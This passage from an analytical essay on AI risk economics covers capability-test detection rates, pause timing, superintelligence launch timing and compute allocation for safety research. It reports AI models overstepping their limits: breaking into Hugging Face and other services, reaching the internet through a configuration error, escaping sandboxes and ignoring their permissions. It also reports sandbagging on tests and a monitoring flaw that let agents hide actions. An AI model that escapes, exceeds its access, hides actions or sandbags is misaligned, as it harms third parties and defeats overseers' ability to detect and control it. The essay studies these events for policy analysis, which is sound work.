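These figures assume that the pilot can't cause the catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face gives some reason to doubt that. If an unsafe system had a 5 percent chance of causing a loss of 10,000 during the pilot, the expected loss would be 50, more than the project could earn with any of the tests in the table.

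### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose a developer runs n independent trials and the model behaves well in all of them. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives p of about 3/n, which is the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be 0.3 percent, which would mean 30,000 failures a day if customers used the model 10 million times a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

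Running more trials makes a test more likely to catch an unsafe system. If the system misbehaves in one trial out of 1,000, about 1,600 trials have an 80 percent chance of catching it, and about 2,400 have a 91 percent chance. By this arithmetic, a test that is too weak for a loss of 10,000 needs only about 800 more trials to be strong enough.

The trials may not be independent. If they are all variations on a few tasks, thousands of them may reveal little more than the first dozen. The trials must also resemble real use. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that observing a model in the laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about how it behaves elsewhere, or how it interacts with users and other models.

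A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. If one unsafe system in ten reliably passed this way, no number of trials could raise the detection rate above 90 percent, and the pilot with a loss of 10,000 would never be worth starting. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, has observed models deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, known as sandbagging. It is hard to know how common sandbagging is among the models that matter most, because when it succeeds, the results look the same as those of a model without the dangerous capability.

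### Tests that only set a lower bound

The invented project has systems that are either safe or unsafe. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, let danger vary along a scale. Evaluators have a set of tests ordered by the severity of the capability that each can detect. Their estimate of a model's danger is the highest level at which any test detects something. The model may be more dangerous than this, so the estimate is a lower bound. (False positives could push it too high, but Bova and colleagues assume there are none.)

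Let y be the model's true level of danger and y* the threshold at which the developer should act. If r(u) is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u, the chance of missing a crossing is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

Only tests for danger levels between the threshold and the model's true level can catch it. On a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 5 and a detection rate of 0.5 at every level, a model at level 10 has a probability of exp(−2.5), or about 8 percent, of going undetected. For a model at 5.5, the probability is 78 percent. This kind of gate is therefore much better at stopping models far beyond the threshold than models just over it.

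Bova and colleagues then gradually reduce testing above level 6, as might happen if evaluators had no money to design harder tests. The chance of missing a level-10 model rises to about 40 percent. If the threshold is also above level 6, the chance exceeds 80 percent. Quadrupling the initial detection rate keeps the chance of a miss near 10 percent in the first case but doesn't help in the second.

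If evaluators concentrate every test around the threshold, they can't see danger rising towards it and may have no response ready. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also expect competition to shorten the time for testing, and warn that people working to a deadline may dismiss early signs of danger as false positives.

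The numbers are illustrative, and nobody can yet replace the invented project's 80 percent with a well-founded figure. Bova and colleagues looked at real evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and concluded that it is difficult to infer detection rates from them.

### The gates that developers have written

OpenAI's main gates are in its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during its development as well as before deployment.

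If a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI must add safeguards, and the project continues once the company judges them sufficient, whereas failing the test in the invented example ends the project. OpenAI's process therefore depends on a judgment about the model and another about the safeguards. Touzet and colleagues object that capability scores are only inputs to an estimate of risk, which also requires the likelihood and amount of harm. Gan's proposed ceiling on monthly risk would base the decision on that estimate.

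Anthropic's gates are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing, but it removed that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause under the new policy if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The same test result can now stop a project or let it continue, depending on how far rivals are behind Anthropic.

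### The stops of 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, the first time because of the July attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models had broken into four services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time, as *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. Some resumed under new controls, and others needed further changes.

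The next stop came after OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the threshold for Critical cybersecurity capability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported.

On 18 August, the company announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.) It kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones, much as Roberts and Weitzman would advise. It restarted the large run on 28 August, and in early September it confirmed that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

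Later in September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

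It also shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September.

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Condition for resuming | Set in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running with code or internet tools, July | Attack on Hugging Face | Clearance of each workload | No |
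| Internal work on Astra, 7 August | Possible Critical capability | Stricter security controls | Threshold yes, detailed controls no |
| Reinforcement learning on models for deployment, two weeks | The attack and the evidence about Astra | Hardened research environments, wider monitoring | No |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | The same | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs | No |
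| Training of the most capable models, 11 days to 1 October | Research model reached the internet | Attacks by test agents, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown | No |

The last column is based on OpenAI's own chronology, in which the company defined the stronger security requirements in the weeks after the July attack. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said teams could not proceed until their work met the requirements, for "as long as it takes". A stage gate should work this way, letting work resume when it meets a standard instead of on a set date. But OpenAI wanted to resume, and it both wrote the standard after the attack and judged whether it had met it.

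On 31 August, Anthropic said that it too had stopped some work, halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during evaluations.

OpenAI deserves credit for stopping without a written rule that obliged it to, since the right to abandon or delay a project is valuable only if the developer uses it. The loss from the delay itself was also fairly small, since even a model that lost half its value in a year would lose about 2 percent in 11 days. OpenAI says the security work also brought great cost and delays to its research, so the total loss was larger. But two of the three triggers were escapes that had already happened, whereas a gate is supposed to find the danger before the model acts on it.

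### Reviewing a project while it runs

Roberts and Weitzman shorten their stages until the funder is reviewing the project continuously. OpenAI's new monitoring system comes close to this. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff. OpenAI expects the staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

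This criterion is set in advance and puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is appropriate when a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm. However, OpenAI estimates that the system's monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used to run the monitored models.

Monitoring fails if a model can avoid it. In October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

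OpenAI has since begun to write down more of its criteria. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called the safety case an aspiration and was still writing the framework.

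By 18 November, OpenAI had set out three stages in *Managing frontier AI risk*: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it can advance. Internal deployment now has its own review, which matters because the July attack happened before any release. The reviews will be a stronger check if OpenAI sets the passing standard before it sees a model's results, and if someone outside the company can confirm that the model met the standard.

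## When delay lowers the risk of catastrophe and when it raises it

Delay lowers the risk of catastrophe only if people use the time to learn or build something useful. OpenAI used its 11-day pause in September 2026 to attack its own defences and repair the flaws it found. If it had just waited, the models would have been as dangerous after the pause as before.

A pause gives people time to collect evidence that arrives by itself, but it postpones what they can learn only by building or using the technology. It also leaves time for dedicated safety research, if somebody assigns people and compute to it. The state risk from models already in use grows with every month of delay.

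### A pause in numbers

Take an invented developer that is about to train a much stronger model. The step carries a cumulative hazard of 0.50, which is a 39 percent probability of catastrophe. Existing models add 0.01 for every month that the developer waits, while safety work cuts the hazard of the step at a rate of 5 percent a month. After a pause of t months, the total is

H(t) = 0.01t + 0.50e^(−0.05t)

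The first month of the pause cuts the step's hazard by about 0.025 and adds 0.01 of hazard from waiting. Each later month cuts less, because less of the step's hazard is left. The developer should go ahead when another month would add as much hazard as it removes, which happens at t = ln(2.5)/0.05, or about 18 months.

| Length of pause | Hazard from waiting | Hazard of the step | Probability of catastrophe |
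|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 39% |
| 6 months | 0.06 | 0.37 | 35% |
| 12 months | 0.12 | 0.27 | 33% |
| 18 months | 0.18 | 0.20 | 32% |
| 24 months | 0.24 | 0.15 | 32% |
| 36 months | 0.36 | 0.08 | 36% |
| 48 months | 0.48 | 0.05 | 41% |

The exact length of the pause matters little, since stopping six months early or late makes a difference of less than one percentage point, but a pause of more than about 45 months is worse than none. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the same two dangers. He finds that the best time to deploy is when the rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

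Whether delay lowers the risk depends heavily on how productive the safety research is. The research has to cut the step's hazard by more than 2 percent a month before any pause is worthwhile. At 1 percent a month, an 18-month pause raises the probability of catastrophe from 39 to 45 percent, and with no progress the probability rises to 49 percent. Very productive research shortens the best pause because the work is soon done. At 20 percent a month, the best pause is less than a year and leaves a 15 percent risk. In this example, no constant rate of progress makes the best pause longer than about 18 months.

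Gan points out that nobody has measured this rate. In his scenario, which he fits to the AI Futures Project's judgments, a developer that puts all its compute into safety research halves the hazard in 2.9 months, a rate of about 24 percent a month. In the invented example, this rate gives a best pause of about 10 months and a 14 percent probability of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that safety researchers can now achieve much more in the same time because of the models available to them. He may be right, but a developer can't determine from this whether its own rate is above or below 2 percent.

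Safety research might also make the existing models less dangerous, for example through better monitoring. If the research cuts the hazard of waiting at the same 5 percent a month, the total becomes 0.20 + 0.30e^(−0.05t), which falls throughout the pause. The probability of catastrophe is 28 percent after 18 months and 22 percent after 36, and approaches 18 percent. The developer would then have no safety reason to end the pause, but it might still do so because the pause was delaying benefits or because a rival was not waiting. If the research helps with only half of the waiting hazard, the best pause is about 28 months.

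### When standing still is dangerous

The invented pause has one step. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider the whole future of technology. They begin with state risk alone, so that the hazard δ depends only on how advanced technology is, which they call A. The cumulative hazard is then

∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

Each level of technology adds to the total hazard an amount equal to its hazard rate divided by the speed at which society passes through it. If a stretch of development has a hazard rate of 1 percent a month, crossing it in two years adds 0.24 to the total, and crossing it in one year adds 0.12. Going faster may therefore lower the total even if it raises this year's hazard by bringing society to the dangerous levels sooner.

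Acceleration lowers the risk of catastrophe if the hazard eventually falls towards zero quickly enough that the total hazard over time is finite. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration cannot make it more likely. Stopping forever at any level of technology with a positive hazard also makes catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The hazard might be lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in disaster.

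They also offer a reason why the hazard might fall. In their model, society can consume up to A but consumes only a share x of it, giving up the rest for safety. The hazard is proportional to A^α x^β, with β greater than α. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling A without changing x doubles the hazard, but doubling A and halving x halves the hazard and leaves consumption unchanged. As people grow richer, they value an extra dollar of consumption less and staying alive more, so they may be willing to make this exchange. The hazard first rises and then falls, a pattern known as a Kuznets curve, which some economists have proposed for pollution.

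This mechanism is probably weak within a single AI project, which lasts months or a few years, because a society takes decades to grow much richer. It also depends on the decision-maker bearing the losses from a catastrophe, and limited liability shields a developer's owners from most of them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that extreme enough policy failures can reverse their result.

Their result also requires every technology that affects the hazard to speed up together. They give a counterexample in which safety measures improve over time, regardless of technology. The hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and grows as (1 + t)^k. When k is 0, the cumulative hazard is 1, which gives a 63 percent probability of catastrophe. Raising k to 0.5 doubles the cumulative hazard and raises the probability to 86 percent, and when k is 1 or more, catastrophe is certain. A frontier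 developer is closer to this case than to a balanced acceleration, because doubling the pace of its capability research doesn't make governments write rules or hospitals prepare for engineered diseases twice as fast.

If each dangerous experiment has the same chance of disaster whenever it happens, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total step risk, and only cancelling some of them lowers it. But haste may make each experiment more dangerous, because developers have less time to learn from the last one. According to a passage from the revised paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth in that case raises step risk, and the safest speed can be finite but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

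Suppose a developer takes T months to get through a dangerous stage. State risk adds 0.01 a month, and the monthly step hazard is 1/T², so going twice as fast quadruples that hazard. The total risk is 0.01T + 1/T, which is lowest at 10 months, at 0.20. Taking 5 months or 20 gives 0.25. Delay therefore lowers the total risk up to 10 months and raises it after that.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the revision that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. That rate can still be lower than the current one, so 2PM, a business commentary, is wrong to infer from this conclusion that slowing down usually increases the danger.

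### Counting the people who die while waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) includes a much larger harm from delay. He compares launching superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes a successful launch would prevent most of those deaths. He counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

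In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever, and so would live about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching at once raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when x is below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, x would have to be below 33 percent.

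Average life expectancy can rise even if almost everyone dies. If 97 percent of people died and the other 3 percent lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, slightly more than if everyone lived for 40. In Bostrom's later models, each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. But applying the central value he takes from health economics to this simple choice would still give a threshold of about 93 percent.

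He then lets the developer choose a date. The risk of a launch starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1/40) before a successful launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after it. The best wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies it to several cases.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
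|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

As in the hypothetical pause, waiting is pointless if research progresses slowly, and the wait can be short if progress is fast. With progress of 1 percent a year, launching at once is better under the formula, even with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, because more people would die of other causes during the wait than the research would save.

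Other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the wait. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent extends the 8-month wait in the table to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries of life that success would bring count for less. If, with the same discounting, life after the launch would be twice as good, the wait falls to zero.

The choice of whose deaths to count matters more than any of this. Suppose a decider cares only about whether humanity survives, and the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year until a successful launch removes it. In the case where the initial launch risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is then about 29 years instead of 8 months. The wait is longer because ordinary deaths don't end the species, so this decider doesn't count them.

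### Why a late pause may be worth more

Bostrom's multiphase model replaces the constant rate of safety progress with one that varies over time. In Phase 1, AGI doesn't exist yet, and researchers can study only its predecessors. Phase 2 begins when a developer could deploy AGI but chooses to wait. Researchers can now examine the system itself and use its abilities in their work, so progress is very rapid for some weeks or months and still fast for about another year. It then returns to roughly its Phase 1 pace for several years before becoming very slow.

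For a wide range of starting risks, the best pause in Phase 2 lasts from a few months to a few years. If the developer can also control the length of Phase 1, it should often shorten that phase to reach the productive period sooner. Bostrom summarizes this combination as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The invented pause shows how much this timing could matter. Suppose that, once the new model exists, safety work cuts the hazard by 15 percent a month for six months and by 1 percent a month after that. The developer should end the pause after six months, when it has made as much progress as it would have in 18 months at 5 percent a month. Because the pause is a third as long, the probability of catastrophe is 23 percent instead of 32 percent.

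This requires that building the model is safe and only deploying it is dangerous. The July attack on Hugging Face is evidence against that, since an internal research model was the main cause. If much of the step's hazard arises during training, a pause afterwards comes too late to remove it. Bostrom also assumes the burst of rapid progress, though this is plausible.

In another version, the developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is. The initial risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20 percent, the developer tests the system. The probability of failing the test equals the current risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk passes four times out of five. Even such weak tests help, because the developer can launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures, instead of launching on a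 fixed date.

A badly designed pause can also raise the danger. Bostrom's examples include work moving to less careful countries and a temporary halt becoming permanent. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance explosively when it ends. In the invented case of the dangerous stretch, a developer that idles for 5 months and then crosses in 5 to meet its original date faces a total hazard of 0.30, compared with 0.20 if it crosses steadily in 10. Bostrom prefers that a leading developer use up some of its own lead, because such a pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up.

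### Replies to Bostrom

Critics objected mainly to the person-affecting view. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter argued that if humanity should gamble almost anything on long life for the present generation, and only AI can provide it, the answer follows without any mathematics. Existing people also want their children to live and the world to continue. Bostrom replied that he was working out what the view implies as one reasonable component of ethics, and that he doesn't endorse it as the whole. He added that governments' behavior fits concern for current citizens better than equal concern for all possible future people. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

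That answer seems right, and it limits what the results can support. Bostrom wrote in his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had also planned to analyse which timing minimises existential risk, but left this out because the paper was already long.

Other commenters pointed out that a failed launch might be worse than death, for example if a few people controlled the AI and kept everyone else in servitude. If failure were as bad as success is good, the 97 percent threshold would fall to about 49 percent. Another commenter asked why Bostrom hadn't estimated the chance that medicine will extend lives without superintelligence. He does model a sudden fall in the death rate, which lengthens the best pause, but not dramatically unless the decider discounts the future very little.

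In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Learning from time or from use

Bostrom's tests produce information before the launch, but economists who study how quickly society should adopt AI disagree about whether that is possible. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) favour a gradual rollout because harms will come to light over time and society can then avoid them. Gans (2024) finds in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that learning from real-world use generally favours faster adoption.

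*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, explains that the result can reverse depending on whether people can discover the harms without deploying the AI. Gans calls such discovery lab learning and doubts that it will reveal harms such as the costs of misinformation.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be harmless, and worth 10 a year, or harmful, and do net damage of 15 a year. Releasing it to everyone has an expected value of −2.5 in the first year. If outside studies will show by next year whether it is harmful, the company should wait for them. If only use can show this, the company will learn nothing by waiting. Releasing the product to a tenth of the customers has an expected value of −0.25 in the first year and gives the company an even chance of earning 10 a year afterwards.

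The trial does limited harm because the company can withdraw a harmful product, which stops the damage. Economic Policy limits the argument for a slow rollout to risks that don't threaten humanity's existence. The argument for learning from use should be limited at least as strictly, because when the possible harm is a catastrophe, the first clear evidence may be the catastrophe itself.

Harm can also take time to appear. Matti Liski and François Salanié study experiments that may lead to a catastrophe after a random delay, so past decisions may already have triggered one that has not yet occurred. If the delay is long, a few months without harm are weak evidence of safety. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, and that the harm takes 12 months on average to appear, with the same chance of appearing each month if it hasn't already. After six months without harm, the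 probability that the model is harmful is still 6 percent, and after a year it is 4 percent. If harm usually appeared within a month, six months without it would be almost conclusive. Waiting therefore provides some information even if nobody does any research, but a developer that releases a stronger model every six months will release about two more in the average time harm takes to appear.

A regulator may not know whether a company learns mainly by waiting or by expanding, and the company may not tell it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how fast the technology can grow in scale and changes as information arrives. A company with worrying private information can go slower than the cap, but an overconfident one can't go faster. They prove that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company's preferences or way of learning. It is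 also the only such rule that is time-consistent, meaning the regulator will still want to follow it later. An earlier version, in Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025), *Robust Technology Regulation*, lets a company expand without extra tax up to a limit that the regulator keeps revising.

The regulator still has to choose how fast use may grow, which is harder when harm is delayed. If the limit allows use to double every three months and a harm takes a year to appear, use will have grown sixteenfold before anyone sees the harm caused at the original scale.

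## Dividing a developer's compute between capability, safety and customers

In the earlier examples of pauses, safety research cut the hazard at a fixed monthly rate. That rate depends partly on how much compute the developer gives to safety research, and any extra compute has to come from customers or capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks which of the two should give up compute, and when. In his paper on risk ceilings, he uses the same model to ask whether a regulator can limit both the monthly hazard and the delay.

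### Four proposals for slowing development

Both papers take their main numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In August 2026, the group proposed four rules that the American government could impose on frontier developers:

- A pause, during which developers use all their compute to serve outside customers.
- Compute floors, such as a minimum of 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research.
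- A lag, under which developers can use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A risk ceiling, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with outside assessors estimating the danger.

The group sees the pause as a stopgap and thinks a well-run risk ceiling would be best, because it rewards a developer for slowing down only when doing so reduces risk. But the ceiling is also the hardest rule to run, because developers would press the assessors for low risk estimates and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

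Compute floors are easier to check, but a regulator would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two. It would therefore require developers to publish the code and results of whatever they do with their safety compute. A developer that used this compute to build stronger models would then pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors. However, developers may keep their best secret methods out of these experiments, which would make the research less relevant to the most advanced models. The group would start the safety floor at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if developers effectively spent it all on capability, and raise it once the rules worked.

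In the worked example, which illustrates the risk ceiling, the group imagines the assessors finding a 75 percent chance of losing control within 18 months at full speed. The 18 months run from when AI automates all software engineering to when it beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The ceiling lowers the risk to about 40 percent. The group also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, which limits how long those developers can wait. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers the risk figures only as examples, so the probabilities that Gan derives from them are not forecasts.

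### A model of one developer

Gan models the 18 months of the worked example, which he calls the takeoff period. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here K is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. The productivity of that research, φ(F), rises tenfold over the period because better models help build their successors. Research speed is proportional to the square root of x, so halving x slows research by about 29 percent instead of 50. Halving x would delay the end of the period by only 4.1 months, because the developer's compute keeps growing.

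Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)]

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety research. Gan sets σ, the productivity of safety research, at 0.086 a month. With the usual 5 percent share, a month of work then removes 8.3 percent of every later hazard. The first half in the brackets is what the developer learns without dedicated compute, for example by studying the models its customers use. The second half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and giving safety research all the compute speeds it up 2.7 times.

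The hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

where h is the state risk of a model at the current level of capability and k is the step risk of each gain. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

Gan scales h and k so that running at full speed, with 50 percent of compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, produces the 75 percent risk. He assumes that half of the cumulative hazard is state risk and that three quarters of it comes in the upper half of the capability range, which the developer crosses in the last three months. He also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period.

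Since 75 percent is at the high end of published estimates, Gan repeats the calculation with 25 percent, the probability the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 to an AI takeover by 2100.

### Who should give up the compute

Giving more compute to safety reduces the services customers receive, whether the compute comes from serving them or from capability research. Taking it from serving them reduces today's services, and taking it from research makes them wait longer for better models. Gan imagines a regulator that allows customers to lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. He values services by the square root of compute times model quality, so losing the first chips matters less to customers than losing the last.

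Moving compute from customers to safety research does not delay new models, because capability research still gets half of the compute. If the shares are held constant over time, the regulator's limit allows safety research 14.8 percent instead of 5, which leaves customers 35.2 percent instead of 45. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent.

Moving compute to safety from capability research allows the same extra safety work as moving it from customers, but also slows development. Safety knowledge then has more time to build up before each dangerous level, but the developer spends longer at each level, which adds state risk. In this scenario, the benefit of the extra time outweighs the added state risk. Starting from the 50, 14.8 and 35.2 percent shares, moving one percentage point of compute to safety from capability research reduces the hazard by 25 percent more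 than moving one from customers.

The remaining question is whether the greater safety is worth the services customers lose because of the delay. We can work this out in Gan's units of service. At full speed, customers receive 31.3 units during the takeoff period.

1. Taking one percentage point of compute from customers costs them 0.393 units.
2. A point from capability research cuts 25 percent more hazard, so it is the better source if it costs less than 25 percent more, or 0.491 units.
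3. Better models arrive later during the takeoff period, which costs 0.297 units. This leaves 0.194 units for the cost of finishing late.
4. The developer finishes 0.11 months late. During that time, customers get 0.568 units from the nearly finished model. Finishing late costs them less than 0.194 units only if the finished model would have served them less than about 34 percent better.
5. Because value rises with the square root of compute, 34 percent more value takes about 1.8 times as much compute. Customers have 35.2 percent, so the threshold is 63.5 percent, allowing for rounding.

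If customers can use more than 63.5 percent of the compute once development is finished, the compute for extra safety research should come from the customers' share. Below that, some should come from capability research as well. Gan considers two cases. If all the chips used for capability research can switch to serving customers, the customers' share rises from 45 to 95 percent, so they lose a lot from each month of delay. If none of the chips can switch, the customers' share stays at 45 percent and they lose much less.

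Anthropic's registration statement, which it filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, gives some support to both cases. Gan reports that the company describes its compute as a single pool that it can direct to any use. It also warns that it may end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs.

Raising the safety share reduces the probability of catastrophe much more than choosing the best source for that compute. If none of the chips can switch between uses, the best constant shares are 40.7 percent for capability research, 14.3 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. The probability of catastrophe is then 54.8 percent, compared with 57.7 percent if the extra safety compute comes entirely from the customers' share.

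### What changes the threshold

The threshold moves a long way when Gan changes his assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Three quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 75.2% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
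| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% |
| Service value rises with the fourth root of compute | 239.9% |
| Service value rises with compute to the power ¾ | 42.9% |

A threshold above 100 percent means that the compute should come from capability research, however much customers could use. The starting share of capability research matters because a developer that already does a lot of it loses little time by giving up one percentage point. When the regulator allows larger losses, customers have less compute left and each further point hurts them more, so capability research becomes the better source. Doubling the takeoff period to 36 months hardly changes the threshold, which becomes 60.9 percent.

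The value of services is the most important assumption in the table, and the evidence doesn't favour the baseline. The baseline's square root implies that customers would buy 2 percent more when the price falls by 1 percent. Gan cites estimates that they buy only slightly more than 1 percent extra, which means the value of additional compute falls off much faster than in his baseline. With those estimates, the threshold rises far above 100 percent, and the compute for safety should always come from capability research. These are short-run estimates, and customers may respond more once they have had time to find new uses for cheap AI. Even so, I would not conclude from the 63.5 percent figure that the compute should come from customers.

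### Why safety research should come early

With constant shares, the developer does the same proportion of safety research in every month. Front-loading improves on this by moving safety research towards the start. Let s be the safety share, i the customers' share and A the cumulative hazard still ahead. If safety research stays equally productive, Gan finds that the best schedule satisfies

d/dt ln(s/i) = −2λ/A − G − μ × dF/dt + 2r

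whenever no limit stops the developer from moving compute between safety research and customers.

The first term reflects the remaining danger, which shrinks as time passes. Knowledge gained in the first month protects the developer for the whole period, while knowledge gained in the last month protects it for only a few weeks. The growth rate of compute, G, is a second reason to start early. Diverting a tenth of the developer's chips takes eight times as many chips from customers once the total has grown eightfold. Model quality, which rises at the rate μ × dF/dt, also favors starting early, because each chip does more for customers later.

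Only the discount rate r, at 3 percent a year, tends to raise the ratio of safety compute to customer compute. Compute growth alone outweighs it and lowers the ratio by at least 10.5 percent a month.

The full-speed schedule in the first row of the table takes no compute from customers. The other three schedules all take the same total amount from them. Capability research keeps 50 percent of the compute throughout all four schedules.

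| Safety research's share of compute | Risk if full speed gives 75% | Risk if full speed gives 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% | 13.8% |

Changing the shares once, about 12 months into the takeoff period, provides most of the benefit of front-loading. This helps a regulator because one change is far easier to enforce than several. Letting the developer cut capability research as well improves the best schedule by less than one percentage point.

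The stepped schedule reaches its 5 percent minimum at about month 15, just as the most dangerous three months begin. This makes sense if what the developer learned in the first year still protects it against much stronger models. The AI Futures Project criticises constant compute floors because they mostly add time at low capability. It would rather gain time late, when haste is most dangerous and smarter AI models can help with the research.

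In growth models by Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner, safety's share instead rises over time as societies grow richer. Gan gives services the same weight at every date, so growing wealth has no such effect. His baseline also assumes that the output of safety research depends on its share of compute, not on the number of chips. If more chips made safety research faster, compute growth would be a weaker reason to start early.

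### Learning first and catching up later

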